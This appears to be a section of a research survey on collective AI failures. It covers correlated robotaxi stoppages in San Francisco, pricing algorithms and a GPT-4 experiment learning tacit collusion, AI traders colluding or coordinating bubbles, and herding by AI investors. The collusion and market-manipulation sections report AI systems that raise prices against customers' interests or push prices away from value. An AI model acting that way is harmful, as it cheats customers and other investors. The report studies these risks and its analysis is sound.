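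A fairly harmless stop becomes a hazard if many cars make it together. Suppose each of 800 cars spends one minute in every 1,000 waiting for help, and the waits are unrelated. On average, fewer than one car is waiting at any moment, and the chance of finding ten or more waiting at once is about one in 70 million. A city could ignore that risk. But if a blackout or a lost connection gives every car the same reason to stop, hundreds may stop together, and the chance of this is the chance of the blackout or the lost connection. Engineers can't distinguish these two situations by testing a single car, because it would wait one minute in 1,000 in either case.

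The conditions that make a single stop tolerable also disappear when many cars stop. On a two-lane street, traffic can pass one stationary car but not two side by side. When one car stops, a helper responds within seconds, and a recovery crew comes if that fails. Waymo told KQED that its own staff or tow trucks had to collect 62 cars during the blackout, and those crews had to drive through the same jams as everyone else.

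This is a common-cause failure, and long queues date back at least to telephone exchanges, so neither stoppage passes the test of mechanism. There is a stronger case that the San Francisco stoppage passes the test of conditions. When traffic lights are out, human drivers decide for themselves when to cross, some too timidly and some too boldly, without waiting for permission from an office. In San Francisco, hundreds of robotaxis followed the same cautious rule and depended on the same small group of people.

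The car's AI was more involved than the bot detector in Cloudflare's outage, because its uncertainty about what it saw triggered the requests. But it did not misread the signals, and a car that sends a request before entering a junction where the signals are out is doing what its designers intended. The fault was that there were too few people to answer the number of requests.

People had foreseen the danger. Months before the state approved the service, the city's transport and fire chiefs reported dozens of robotaxis that had stopped and blocked traffic (Fortune, 2025). Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for emergency plans that allow for lost communications and overwhelmed remote helpers. Queue arithmetic would have been enough to find the weak point. So would an analysis of the control loop between cars and helpers, if someone had applied it to the whole fleet in a blackout.

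### Waymo's safety record

The stoppages have to be weighed against the crashes that driverless cars avoid. In the letter to Senator Markey, Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers in the same areas. Its figure for San Francisco alone is 88%. These are the company's own comparisons, but moderate errors in the estimate for human drivers would not eliminate such a large difference.

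Streetsblog New York City's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) objects that traffic injuries in San Francisco did not fall after Waymo arrived. They rose 0.4%, from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025 (the article's figure of 2.6% is an arithmetic error). This is weak evidence against the cars' safety, because other vehicles still do most of the driving in the city and even perfect robotaxis would hardly change the total. The article's better argument is that as fleets grow, robotaxis could replace bus and train journeys or lead people to travel more, so a lower crash rate per mile might not mean fewer crashes.

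Crash statistics also leave out most of the harm from a stoppage. An ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late does not count as a crash, and a rate per mile is the same whether a hundred cars fail on different days or all at once. Waymo's cars can make a disaster worse even if they are much safer than human drivers on an ordinary day.

### The fixes, and two more stoppages

After the blackout, Waymo set up an automatic alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark an area as blacked out for the cars, which reduces the number of requests they send. A modest reduction could be enough. In the invented example, the helpers could keep up if requests fell by a quarter, from 100 a minute to 75. Waymo also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents and given its emergency-line staff more training, but it would not say how many staff it had added.

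William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended the cars' performance and argued that they could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them cross without confirmation. The new system is a step toward this. It could make the junctions less safe, depending on how often helpers used to answer no, but Waymo has not given a figure.

The blackout fix covers only one reason why many cars might need help at once. An earthquake could block roads and knock out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows, and joint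 exercises to test them. Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the new rules should address.

Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco twice more in 2026, for other reasons. On 4 July, crowds and road closures after a fireworks display trapped some of them in traffic. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports about a dozen stranded cars, while The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports dozens. Some ran out of battery and had to be towed. Waymo blamed the congestion, and neither account mentions traffic lights being out or a shortage of helpers. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the mayor nevertheless asked the state what it could do about robotaxis that make such jams worse.

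On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco and at least five Waymo cars stopped, some of them blocking other traffic. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) describes one that remote staff moved into the right-hand lane only after half an hour of failed attempts. Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026), and had tightened the limits on driving in bad weather. The blackout fix would not have helped, since the signals were not the problem. But once again the same problem affected several cars at once, and they stopped in the road.

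Waymo had reduced the number of cars on the road before that storm, and it suspended the service shortly after 11 a.m. The following week, with more storms forecast, it talked to the city for several days and then paused its Bay Area service earlier, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, as the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported. Pausing early works for a storm that can be forecast, but a substation fire or an earthquake comes without warning.

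## Pricing and trading algorithms that learn not to compete

Some programs that set prices or trade shares learn their own rules by trial and error, unlike Waymo's cars, which waited at dark junctions because of a rule that engineers wrote. When several of these programs learn in the same market, they can arrive at high prices that no seller asked for. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. The sellers benefit, so it is a failure only for their customers and for anyone who relies on competition to keep prices down.

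### Two sellers and a price cut

Suppose two shops, A and B, sell similar bags of coffee that cost them €1 each. Each week, a thousand people buy a bag from A, a bag from B or nothing. If A charges p and B charges r, A's number of customers is

1,000 × x / (x + y + 1), where x = e^(4(2 − p)) and y = e^(4(2 − r)).

The best-known experiments with pricing algorithms use this formula. It gives the following weekly profits:

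| Prices | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge €1.47 | €222 | €222 |
| Both charge €1.92 | €337 | €337 |
| A charges €1.66, B charges €1.92 | €410 | €202 |

The competitive price is about €1.47, because at that price neither shop can earn more by changing only its own price. If both charge €1.92, roughly what a single owner of both shops would charge, each earns 50% more. But shop A could then make €410 in a week by cutting its price to €1.66 while the other stays at €1.92.

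If the cut leads to a week in which both shops charge €1.47, A earns 410 + 222 = €632 over the two weeks, compared with €674 if it had left its price alone. The prospect of a short price war can therefore keep both prices high without any communication between the shops.

### How a program learns to leave the price alone

Most of the experiments use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a. Here s is the pair of prices from the last round, and a is the price to charge now. The entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from choosing a in situation s. After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

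new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)].

The profit from the round is π, and s′ is the situation that follows. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for s′ among all possible next prices a′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight a new experience gets relative to the old estimate. The discount factor δ sets how much a profit earned one round later is worth now. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry, but it sometimes explores by picking a price at random, and does so less and less often.

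Take the two shops, with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. Charging €1.92 for ever is worth 337/(1 − 0.95) = €6,740 to A. If B did not react to a one-week cut, the cut would be worth 410 + 0.95 × 6,740 = €6,813, so suppose A's table contains that figure. But B's program has by now learned to answer a cut with a week at €1.47, and A's own best price in that week is also €1.47. The week after the cut is then worth 222 + 0.95 × 6,740 = €6,625. The next time A tries a cut, its entry becomes

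0.85 × 6,813 + 0.15 × (410 + 0.95 × 6,625) = €6,797.

After seven such trials, the entry falls below €6,740 and A's program stops cutting the price, except when it explores. B's table can fill up in the same way. Neither program contains a concept of punishment or of a rival.

### The experiment of 2020

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set two Q-learning programs against each other in this market. Each could choose from 15 prices, so its table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. A run ended when neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds, and the researchers did 1,000 runs for each setting. They measured the outcome by the profit gain,

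Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, Δ was between 70% and 90%. It was 85% in the main setting, 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven rounds, and the forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. Most of the gain disappeared when programs could not remember past prices or gave little weight to future profit. This is what one would expect if the threat of retaliatory cuts kept prices up.

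### Punishment or habit?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and also got high prices. They then switched off the learning and examined the finished tables. When they forced one program to raise its price, the other usually lowered its own, as it did when the first program cut its price. This fits poorly with the punishment explanation but doesn't refute it, since a rule can punish any departure from the usual price.

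In 914 of the pairs, every possible starting point led back to the same prices, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues found the same in 92% of their runs and took this to mean that the programs could restart cooperation. They also noted that after a small forced cut, both prices fell further before recovering, which they thought a mechanical return could not easily explain. But a fixed table can bring prices back by any path, including one that first goes lower, so the further fall is consistent with both restarted cooperation and a mechanical return.

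The most damaging finding is that the programs had profitable ways to cheat. The one-round cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as in the original study. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the best possible long-term plan against each rival's finished table, and it would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. The gain was 10.4% in five pairs that they trained under the original stopping rule. The programs missed these plans because they had stopped exploring. So the price war does deter a simple cut, but much of the stability comes from neither program having tried the better options.

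Pricing programs can also reach high prices without threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes programs that explore too little and end up with high prices, although they don't remember enough to punish anyone. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers have a nonzero probability of locking into such prices permanently. Customers pay the same with or without threats, but a regulator who tests only for punishment would miss sellers that have merely failed to learn.

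### Would it happen in a real market?

Q-learning is slow. With mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 rounds on average, which is about eight years if prices change every five minutes. They answer that prices begin to rise much earlier, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But the benefit of training in advance is limited. When they paired programs from different runs, the profit gain at first dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that with learning switched off, the price increase shrank by 80% and did not recover.

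Whether pricing programs learn to collude also depends on how they are designed. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning sellers that explore enough do not collude, and notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is common in commercial pricing. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that short-sighted programs lower their prices to the competitive level when they also work out what other prices would have earned.

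A changing market also makes collusion harder. When Calvano and colleagues let a competitor enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 60%, and price cuts were often profitable. Random changes in demand reduced the gain less, to 70–80%. These gains are still large, so collusion in the simulations does not depend on a perfectly steady market, but the simulations are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in an actual shop.

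The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) notes that this software, Pricecast Fuel, relies on neural networks rather than a table. Assad, Clark and colleagues had no list of the stations that used such software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station adjusted its prices. In the 2020 version of their study, margins rose by 9% on average after a station adopted the software, but only if it had local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did.

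Better demand forecasts cannot easily explain this pattern, because they should have helped stations without competitors too. But the software need not have learned to collude. Brown and MacKay (2023) showed in a theoretical model that prices can rise just because one seller's software reacts quickly to the other's prices, which makes undercutting pointless. Researchers would need the programs themselves to tell learned collusion from fast reactions.

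The objection about speed does not apply to language models. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues. In every round, each seller's model received the recent prices and profits, its own earlier notes and an instruction to seek long-run profit. Across 21 runs for each version of the instructions, prices rose above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

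GPT-4's training data presumably included a good deal about price wars, so it did not have to discover them by trial and error. Because the result is sensitive to one sentence, applying it to newer models or other instructions is also risky.

### Traders that hold back

In a financial market, collusion can take the form of trading less. A speculator who knows that a share is worth more than its price wants to buy it, but heavy buying pushes up the price and reveals what the speculator knows. Two competing informed speculators buy more than a cartel would, and both earn less. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated such a market with two Q-learning speculators. The other participants were traders who buy and sell at random ("noise"), investors who respond only to the price, and a market maker who sets it. They ran the simulation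 1,000 times for each setting, and the speculators ended up colluding in two ways.

When noise was low and there were many price-only investors, the speculators learned to punish large price moves. They ignored small departures from the usual price, but when the price moved beyond a threshold, both traded aggressively in the next round and slightly so in the one after, which reduced everyone's profits. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, or three quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make. When the researchers removed the last price from the information the programs used, the extra profit fell to zero.

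This is stronger evidence of a learned threat than the price wars in the 2020 experiment, because the reaction has a threshold and collusion ends when the algorithms lack the information that the threat depends on. Dou and colleagues also found that small changes of strategy were not profitable. They did not rule out that a more elaborate plan could be, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found in the pricing experiment.

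With a lot of noise, or few price-only investors, the speculators shared a learning bias instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bold order earns 40 or loses 20 with equal probability, an average gain of 10, while a cautious order always earns 8. The program's estimate for the bold order starts at 10, and each result counts for a tenth of the new estimate. One loss lowers it to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The program then switches to the cautious order, and the estimate stays too low unless the program happens to try the bold order again while exploring. After a lucky gain, it would keep placing the bold order, and later losses would correct the estimate. Because only bad luck has a lasting effect, both speculators drift towards cautious orders and leave each other more profit.

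The paper calls the two routes collusion through "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". More noise strengthens the bias but weakens the threat, because the price then reveals less about what the other speculator did. Both routes make the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

The runs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds, and the simulated asset got a new value in every round. Even at a thousand rounds a second, the runs would last between six hours and 19 months, and no real asset gets a new value that often. All the speculators in the main experiments also used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues argue that a firm would gain little from a better algorithm, because its competitors would upgrade too and everyone's profits would fall. This seems optimistic about firms' restraint, since the first to upgrade would profit until the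 rest caught up.

### Traders that plan a bubble

In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) describes a second project by the same three researchers, with programs that plan ahead rather than only react to past results. The simulated market now includes investors who buy because the price has been rising. When the asset's value goes up, the speculators buy together and push the price well above that value. The trend-followers then buy too, and the speculators sell to them before the price falls back.

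This is harder to sustain than an ordinary cartel. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, identifies two obstacles. Once the bubble is large, each speculator has an incentive to sell before the others. And if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator who refused to take part. When trend-following was strong, the programs still learned, without communicating, a chain of price triggers that overcame both obstacles.

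Goldstein considers such experiments quite credible as a guide to real markets, because a program, unlike a person in a laboratory, does not know it is in an experiment. It may still behave differently in a real market, where it faces unfamiliar competitors and trend-followers who can learn from their losses. The planning result shows that coordinated manipulation is possible without communication, but not that anyone's trading software is doing it.

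### Why competition law has trouble here

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means having a secret agreement, and that the traders in the first project had none. The objection describes the legal problem well, but it doesn't show that the higher profits are harmless, because economists use the word "collusion" more broadly.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices", a looser category that still requires some form of contact. Under both, a firm may watch its competitors' prices and decide for itself not to undercut them. Courts allow this because they could hardly order a firm to ignore prices that everyone can see, and because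 tacit collusion between people seemed too difficult to be common.

Independent learners therefore fall largely outside these rules in 2026, even if their prices are as high as a cartel's. *Learning to Charge More* observes that the algorithmic cases in American courts have rested on an agreement. In *Topkins*, for example, people who sold posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote software to carry out the agreement. In an article on antitrust policy, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues likewise set apart cases where algorithms only help firms collude in familiar ways, because these raise no new legal issue.

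Antitrust law applies more easily to firms that share one pricing adviser, since each has a contract with the adviser and may pass it confidential data. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. Under the settlement they proposed in November 2025, RealPage may no longer use current private data from competing landlords to recommend rents, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least a year old.

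Competitors do not break the law just by using the same pricing software, however. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing program, because they had not pooled confidential information through it. California law has gone further since January 2026. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and also prohibits coercing a business into adopting the price the algorithm recommends.

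The leading European case, *Eturas* (2016), concerned a booking system that capped the discounts Lithuanian travel agencies could offer and announced the cap in a message. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in collusion unless they distanced themselves from it. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm is responsible for its algorithm's prices much as it is for prices set by an employee. Firms therefore can't blame the software for an illegal agreement, but the rule doesn't make independent learning an agreement.

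Goldstein argues that regulators may have to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent. A rule based only on high prices would be simpler, but it would catch firms whose prices are high for good reasons, such as a popular product or scarce supply.

### What learning without intent adds

People threatened price wars and colluded tacitly before algorithms set prices. Byrne and de Roos (2019), for example, studied petrol stations in Perth, Australia, where the largest chain gradually led its competitors to higher margins through its public prices. The threat of a price war that Q-learning sellers learn is therefore not new, so it fails the test of mechanism.

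The shared learning bias comes closer to passing because no seller has to foresee anyone's reaction, but it too has a precedent in older software. Calvano and colleagues mention research on "collusion by mistake" among revenue-management programs, which hotels and airlines have used for decades. Some of these programs ignored competitors when estimating demand, so they underestimated how many customers a higher price would lose and all charged too much.

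The case for a new kind of failure is stronger under the test of conditions. In early laboratory studies, people often colluded tacitly when there were two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four or more. The Q-learning programs still kept more than half of the possible gain from collusion with four. But later studies found some groups of three or four people who did as well, and Calvano and colleagues did not test people and programs in the same experiment, so it remains uncertain whether software has an advantage. Software does change the evidence that collusion leaves. Human cartels usually had to talk, so investigators could look for meetings and messages. Programs that learn separately leave no such trail, and their owners may not know that the prices are collusive.

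A seller that tests its own program against fixed prices would not find the problem either. An authority could do better by obtaining all the competing programs and running them together, as Calvano and colleagues suggest. It would need the versions that learned together in the market, because programs from separate runs lose most of their coordination when paired.

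## Many investors, few models: simulated runs and correlated selling

Programs that learn to keep prices high earn more for their owners. But in a simulation, similar programs all learned to pull out of a sound investment fund, which left their owners with less than if everyone had stayed.

Runs on funds and banks are much older than AI, and they can happen without any bad news. Suppose 50 people have each put $100 into a fund that will grow by 20% if they leave it alone, and 30 of them can withdraw their $100 early. The fund's assets are hard to sell quickly, so it has to sell $125 worth to pay each person who leaves. If nobody leaves, everyone ends up with $120. But if 29 people leave, the fund has to sell $3,625 of its $5,000. The remaining $1,375 grows to $1,650, and the 21 people left get about $79 each. The thirtieth person therefore does better to leave too and take the $100.

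An investor in this fund earns more by staying if fewer than 20 of the other 29 leave, and more by leaving if more than 20 do. Nobody gains by being the only one to leave or the only one to stay. A false rumour can move the fund from everyone staying to everyone leaving. Even investors who don't believe it have a reason to leave if they expect the others to.

### Thirty learning programs in one fund

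Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, put AI programs in the place of the 30 people. For every dollar in the fund, an investor who stays while W others leave receives

(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ,

where θ measures how good the fund's investments are. The example above has θ = 0.6. Below 0.5, leaving pays more whatever the others do, and above 0.77 staying does. In between, theory allows either outcome.

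The first investors were Q-learning programs, which had 500,000 rounds to learn what staying and leaving earned at each level of θ. When the formula gave the exact payoff, they all left if θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed if it was higher. This is sensible behavior for an investor who expects each of the others to be equally likely to stay or leave.

The researchers then made the return risky. θ became the probability that the investments would double in value, and if they failed, anyone who had stayed got nothing. The average return was the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should have behaved the same way. But the programs now switched to staying only at about 0.85, and they all left even in a range above 0.77, where staying was better on average whatever the others did.

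Anand and colleagues explain this by the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. At θ = 0.8, staying earns an average of $1.60 per dollar if nobody leaves. Each new result counts for a tenth of the program's estimate, so one failure lowers the estimate from $1.60 to $1.44. Five failures in a row lower it to $0.94, less than the certain $1 from leaving. The chance that the next five rounds all fail is only about one in 3,000, but such a streak is almost certain to occur over many thousands of rounds. After that, the program takes the certain dollar and, like the cautious speculators in Dou and colleagues' market, rarely gets a result that could correct its estimate.

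Caution raised the speculators' profits, but in the fund it costs everyone money. It also spreads, because a failure hits every investor who stayed in that round and their estimates fall together. Each program that then leaves reduces the payoff for the rest.

The size of the loss mattered a great deal. When a failure still paid back 75 cents on the dollar, with the average return unchanged, the programs no longer left at levels of θ where staying was clearly better. Slower learning only postponed the run. Constant experimenting would correct the programs' mistakes, but the researchers consider it unrealistic because it costs money. But a real fund manager would probably notice a program that kept giving up an average gain of 60%, so the experiment is better evidence of how such a bias arises than of how long it would last in a real firm.

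### Thirty copies of a language model

The researchers also gave the decision to 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each copy received the same description of the fund and decided once, with no chance to learn. The risk of failure made almost no difference to their choices because they calculated the average return. They all left when θ was below 0.5 and all stayed when it was high.

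In the middle range the copies split. At θ = 0.55, some reasoned that everyone would see that staying was best for the group, and stayed. Others assumed the rest were as likely to leave as to stay, or prepared for the worst case, and left. The researchers had chosen the model's least random setting, so tiny numerical differences between runs were apparently enough to change how a copy reasoned. A manager of such a fund could not have predicted how many investors would leave.

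Less exact information made the copies more predictable. When each received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ, they all followed the same kind of rule and left if the reading fell below a certain level. Fewer copies left when the instructions described the same choice without mentioning funds or investors. The researchers tested only one language model, so copies of another might divide differently between staying and leaving.

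The 30 copies all agreed when the choice was easy, but disagreed when each one's best choice depended on what the others chose. This complicates the worry that investors who share a model will act alike, because how alike they act depends on the question as well as the model.

### Why 10,000 investors can act like three

In a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models. The effect on a market depends on how strongly their decisions are correlated.

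Suppose N investors each decide every day how much to sell, and each one's decision varies with variance σ². Let r be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if their decisions are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. To get the variance of the average decision, add up the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances between different investors, and divide by N²:

(Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²) / N² = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N).

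As the number of investors grows, only the second term in the bracket shrinks. For 10,000 independent investors, the variance of the average is σ²/10,000. With r = 0.3 it is 0.30007σ², about 3,000 times as large, and adding another million investors would hardly reduce it. Three or four independent investors would produce an average about as steady, since 1/0.3 is roughly 3.3.

Suppose each of the 10,000 investors sells on one day in ten. If they decide independently, between 9% and 11% of them sell on almost any day, and buyers can plan for that. If their decisions are correlated with r = 0.3, about 6% might sell on 19 days out of 20 and about 82% on the remaining day. Each investor still sells on one day in ten, so a single account's records would look the same in both cases.

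*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) derives the same limit for AI investors whose estimates share an error, and adds a feedback loop. When these investors sell together, the price falls, which harms the companies, for instance by making it harder for them to raise money. The models are then retrained on the companies' worse results, and their estimates become more pessimistic. In this account, the market is less likely to stay stable when there are more AI investors, their errors are more alike, or prices affect companies more strongly.

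### How alike are language models?

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites two measurements of how similarly leading models judge markets. Ross and colleagues (2026) had language models trade in a simulated market and estimated that about half (0.48) of the variation in one model's behaviour is shared with the others. The correlation was higher for more capable models. Chen and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.78 between two leading models' measures of market sentiment.

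Both figures measure agreement, which can come from shared accuracy as well as shared error. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence of shared error. They found that language models forecasting share returns extrapolate from recent returns about three times as strongly as people do. To tell how much AI raises r, we would also need a comparable figure for agreement among human investors, who read much of the same news.

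A shared model can do harm even if it is more accurate than the judgement it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this in 2021, in a result that Kohli cites. An invented example shows how. Two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good, and a coin toss decides which firm picks first. A recruiting program ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. Each firm's own staff are slightly less accurate, ranking the good applicant first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%.

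If both firms use the program, the second firm has to take the next name on the same list, and one of the two gets the good applicant 80% of the time. If both rely on their own staff, the second firm's separate judgment can correct the first firm's mistake, and one of them gets the good applicant 81% of the time. But if only one firm switches to the program, its own chance rises from 41% to 47.5%. Once both have switched, each has a 40% chance, and a firm that went back to relying on its staff would have only 37.5%. As with the shortcut in Braess's paradox, each firm does better to use the program whatever the other does, but both end up slightly worse off than if neither had used it.

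### A simulated market of AI advisers

Kohli also built a simulated market in which AI advisers manage people's savings. Each adviser forms a view of the shares of 20 large American companies, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades. The share returns come from real data for 1990 to 2022, and the advisers' own trades also move the prices.

The correlation between two clients' views is

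r = (1 − h) × (c + (1 − c)H).

Here h is the part of the variation in views that comes from each client's own circumstances, c is the part of the models' variation that all providers share, and H is the chance that two random clients use the same provider. One company accounted for 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, which gives H = 0.66. With c = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues and h = 0.4, r is about 0.49, so the advisers' views vary like those of two independent investors, however many clients they have. Even if every client had a different provider, the equivalent number of independent investors would rise only to 3.5. Kohli calls this limit the "monoculture floor".

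The figure of two depends heavily on h, which Kohli assumed. If personal circumstances accounted for 80% of the variation instead of 40%, the same formula would give about six. General chatbot use is also only a rough guide to which models wealth managers buy. For models that businesses pay for, Kohli's figure is 2.7.

In the simulation, such a market did not suffer worse crashes than one with many different models. Kohli measured how far the advisers' trades pushed the whole market down within five days in the worst 1% of cases. When the advisers controlled 5% of the market, this fall was about 1.4%, and a greater concentration of providers did not increase it. An adviser usually sells one share to buy another, so advisers that make the same trades mostly move money between companies.

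The market-wide selling came from automatic rules for limiting risk. Some advisers cut their clients' holdings when prices swung more than usual, and some halved them after a loss of 15%. Each rule protects the client, but many advisers followed it at once because they were all tracking the same prices. Kohli also gave the same opinions to an older kind of automatic adviser, which reviewed its clients once a month on different days. The severe falls were about one and a half to two times as large with the AI advisers as with the older kind.

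Concentration did matter when a single provider made a mistake. Kohli fed a falsely pessimistic view of the market to one provider's clients for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients, but by 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. So the finding that concentration makes no difference to crashes holds for opinions about which shares will beat the others, but not for a shared belief that the whole market is about to fall, which would work like the false report.

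Kohli concludes that monoculture makes investors crowd into the same individual shares, and that a greater variety of models would reduce this crowding. The simulations give only modest support for the second claim. Having ten equal providers reduced the extreme price moves that come from switching between shares by about 1%, which is within the margin of error. The reduction was about 5% when the advisers acted more boldly on their opinions. Making the advice more personal reduced these moves by 10–15%.

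Kohli tested several remedies for market-wide selling:

| Remedy | Change in the severe five-day fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No measurable change |
| Random variation added to each adviser's opinions | Up to 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Limit on the advisers' total trading when it surges | 35% smaller |
| Different settings for each client's risk rules | 52% smaller |
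| The last three together | 63% smaller |

The three successful remedies together had no measurable cost for clients. Adding random variation to the opinions did cost clients money, because it made the advisers trade far more often. Using different settings worked best against the rules that respond to price swings, and trading more slowly worked best against those that respond to losses.

Kohli also replayed past crashes with the advisers added. If they had managed 10% of the market, the 2020 crash would have been 8.6 percentage points deeper, or 2.5 points deeper with the three remedies. In the slower decline of 2008, the advisers sold early and bought back before prices reached the bottom, so the low was slightly higher than without them.

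The replay probably exaggerates the effect in 2020, because it treats the actual fall as caused by news alone. Investors with similar risk rules were already selling, so the simulation partly counts their effect twice. The simulated advisers also follow fixed rules and are not language models. Nobody in the simulation bets against them, whereas in a real market other traders might soften a fall by buying cheap shares, or deepen it by selling before the advisers do.

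### The Bank of England's warnings

In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents responding to the same trigger in the same way could make prices swing more violently in a crisis. She suggested that markets may need a way to stop all trading, similar to existing circuit breakers, if faulty AI models cause a crash. Trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, she said, but that could change quickly.

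The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, met on 19 November. Its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) warns that AI agents may act against the intentions of their developers and users, both individually and in groups, and that a fault at one shared technology supplier could disrupt many firms at once. Its headline judgements on AI do not mention AI traders that sell together. A week before the meeting, committee member Jonathan Hall had warned that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

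The committee did find that investors had made price falls worse in 2026 by selling together, but it named hedge funds and leveraged exchange-traded funds as the sellers. A leveraged fund borrows to multiply its investors' gains and losses. Suppose one has $100 from investors and $100 in loans, and promises twice the daily return of the shares it holds. If its $200 of shares falls by 10%, it has $180 of shares and its investors' stake drops to $80. To bring its holdings back to twice that stake, it has to sell $20 of shares into a falling market. This kind of automatic selling, which doesn't require AI, caused the severe falls in Kohli's simulation.

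The evidence of correlated selling by AI investors themselves comes from simulations. Kohli notes that large-scale data on trading by AI advisers do not yet exist, and central banks are running simulations of their own. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank of England told Parliament in April that it was testing for herding, and it rejected the criticism that it was waiting to see what happens. In *Project Logos*, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, works with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to find out what makes language models act alike when they manage simulated portfolios. The project was still under way in June 2026.

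Runs and selling by formula both fail the test of mechanism because neither is new. People ran on banks before there were computers, and funds with similar rules sold together in 1987 and 2007. Whether they pass the test of conditions depends on whether AI raises r well above its level among human investors, which nobody has measured in a real market.

A regulator could do so without seeing anyone's account. Kohli proposes that each firm express every client's net trade for the day as a multiple of its usual size. The firms would then combine these numbers so that the regulator sees only the market-wide total, with some random noise to protect privacy. With 10,000 clients, the square of that total averages about 10,000 if they trade independently and about 30 million if r is 0.3.

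## Populations of language-model agents: shared conventions, spreading errors and failed teamwork

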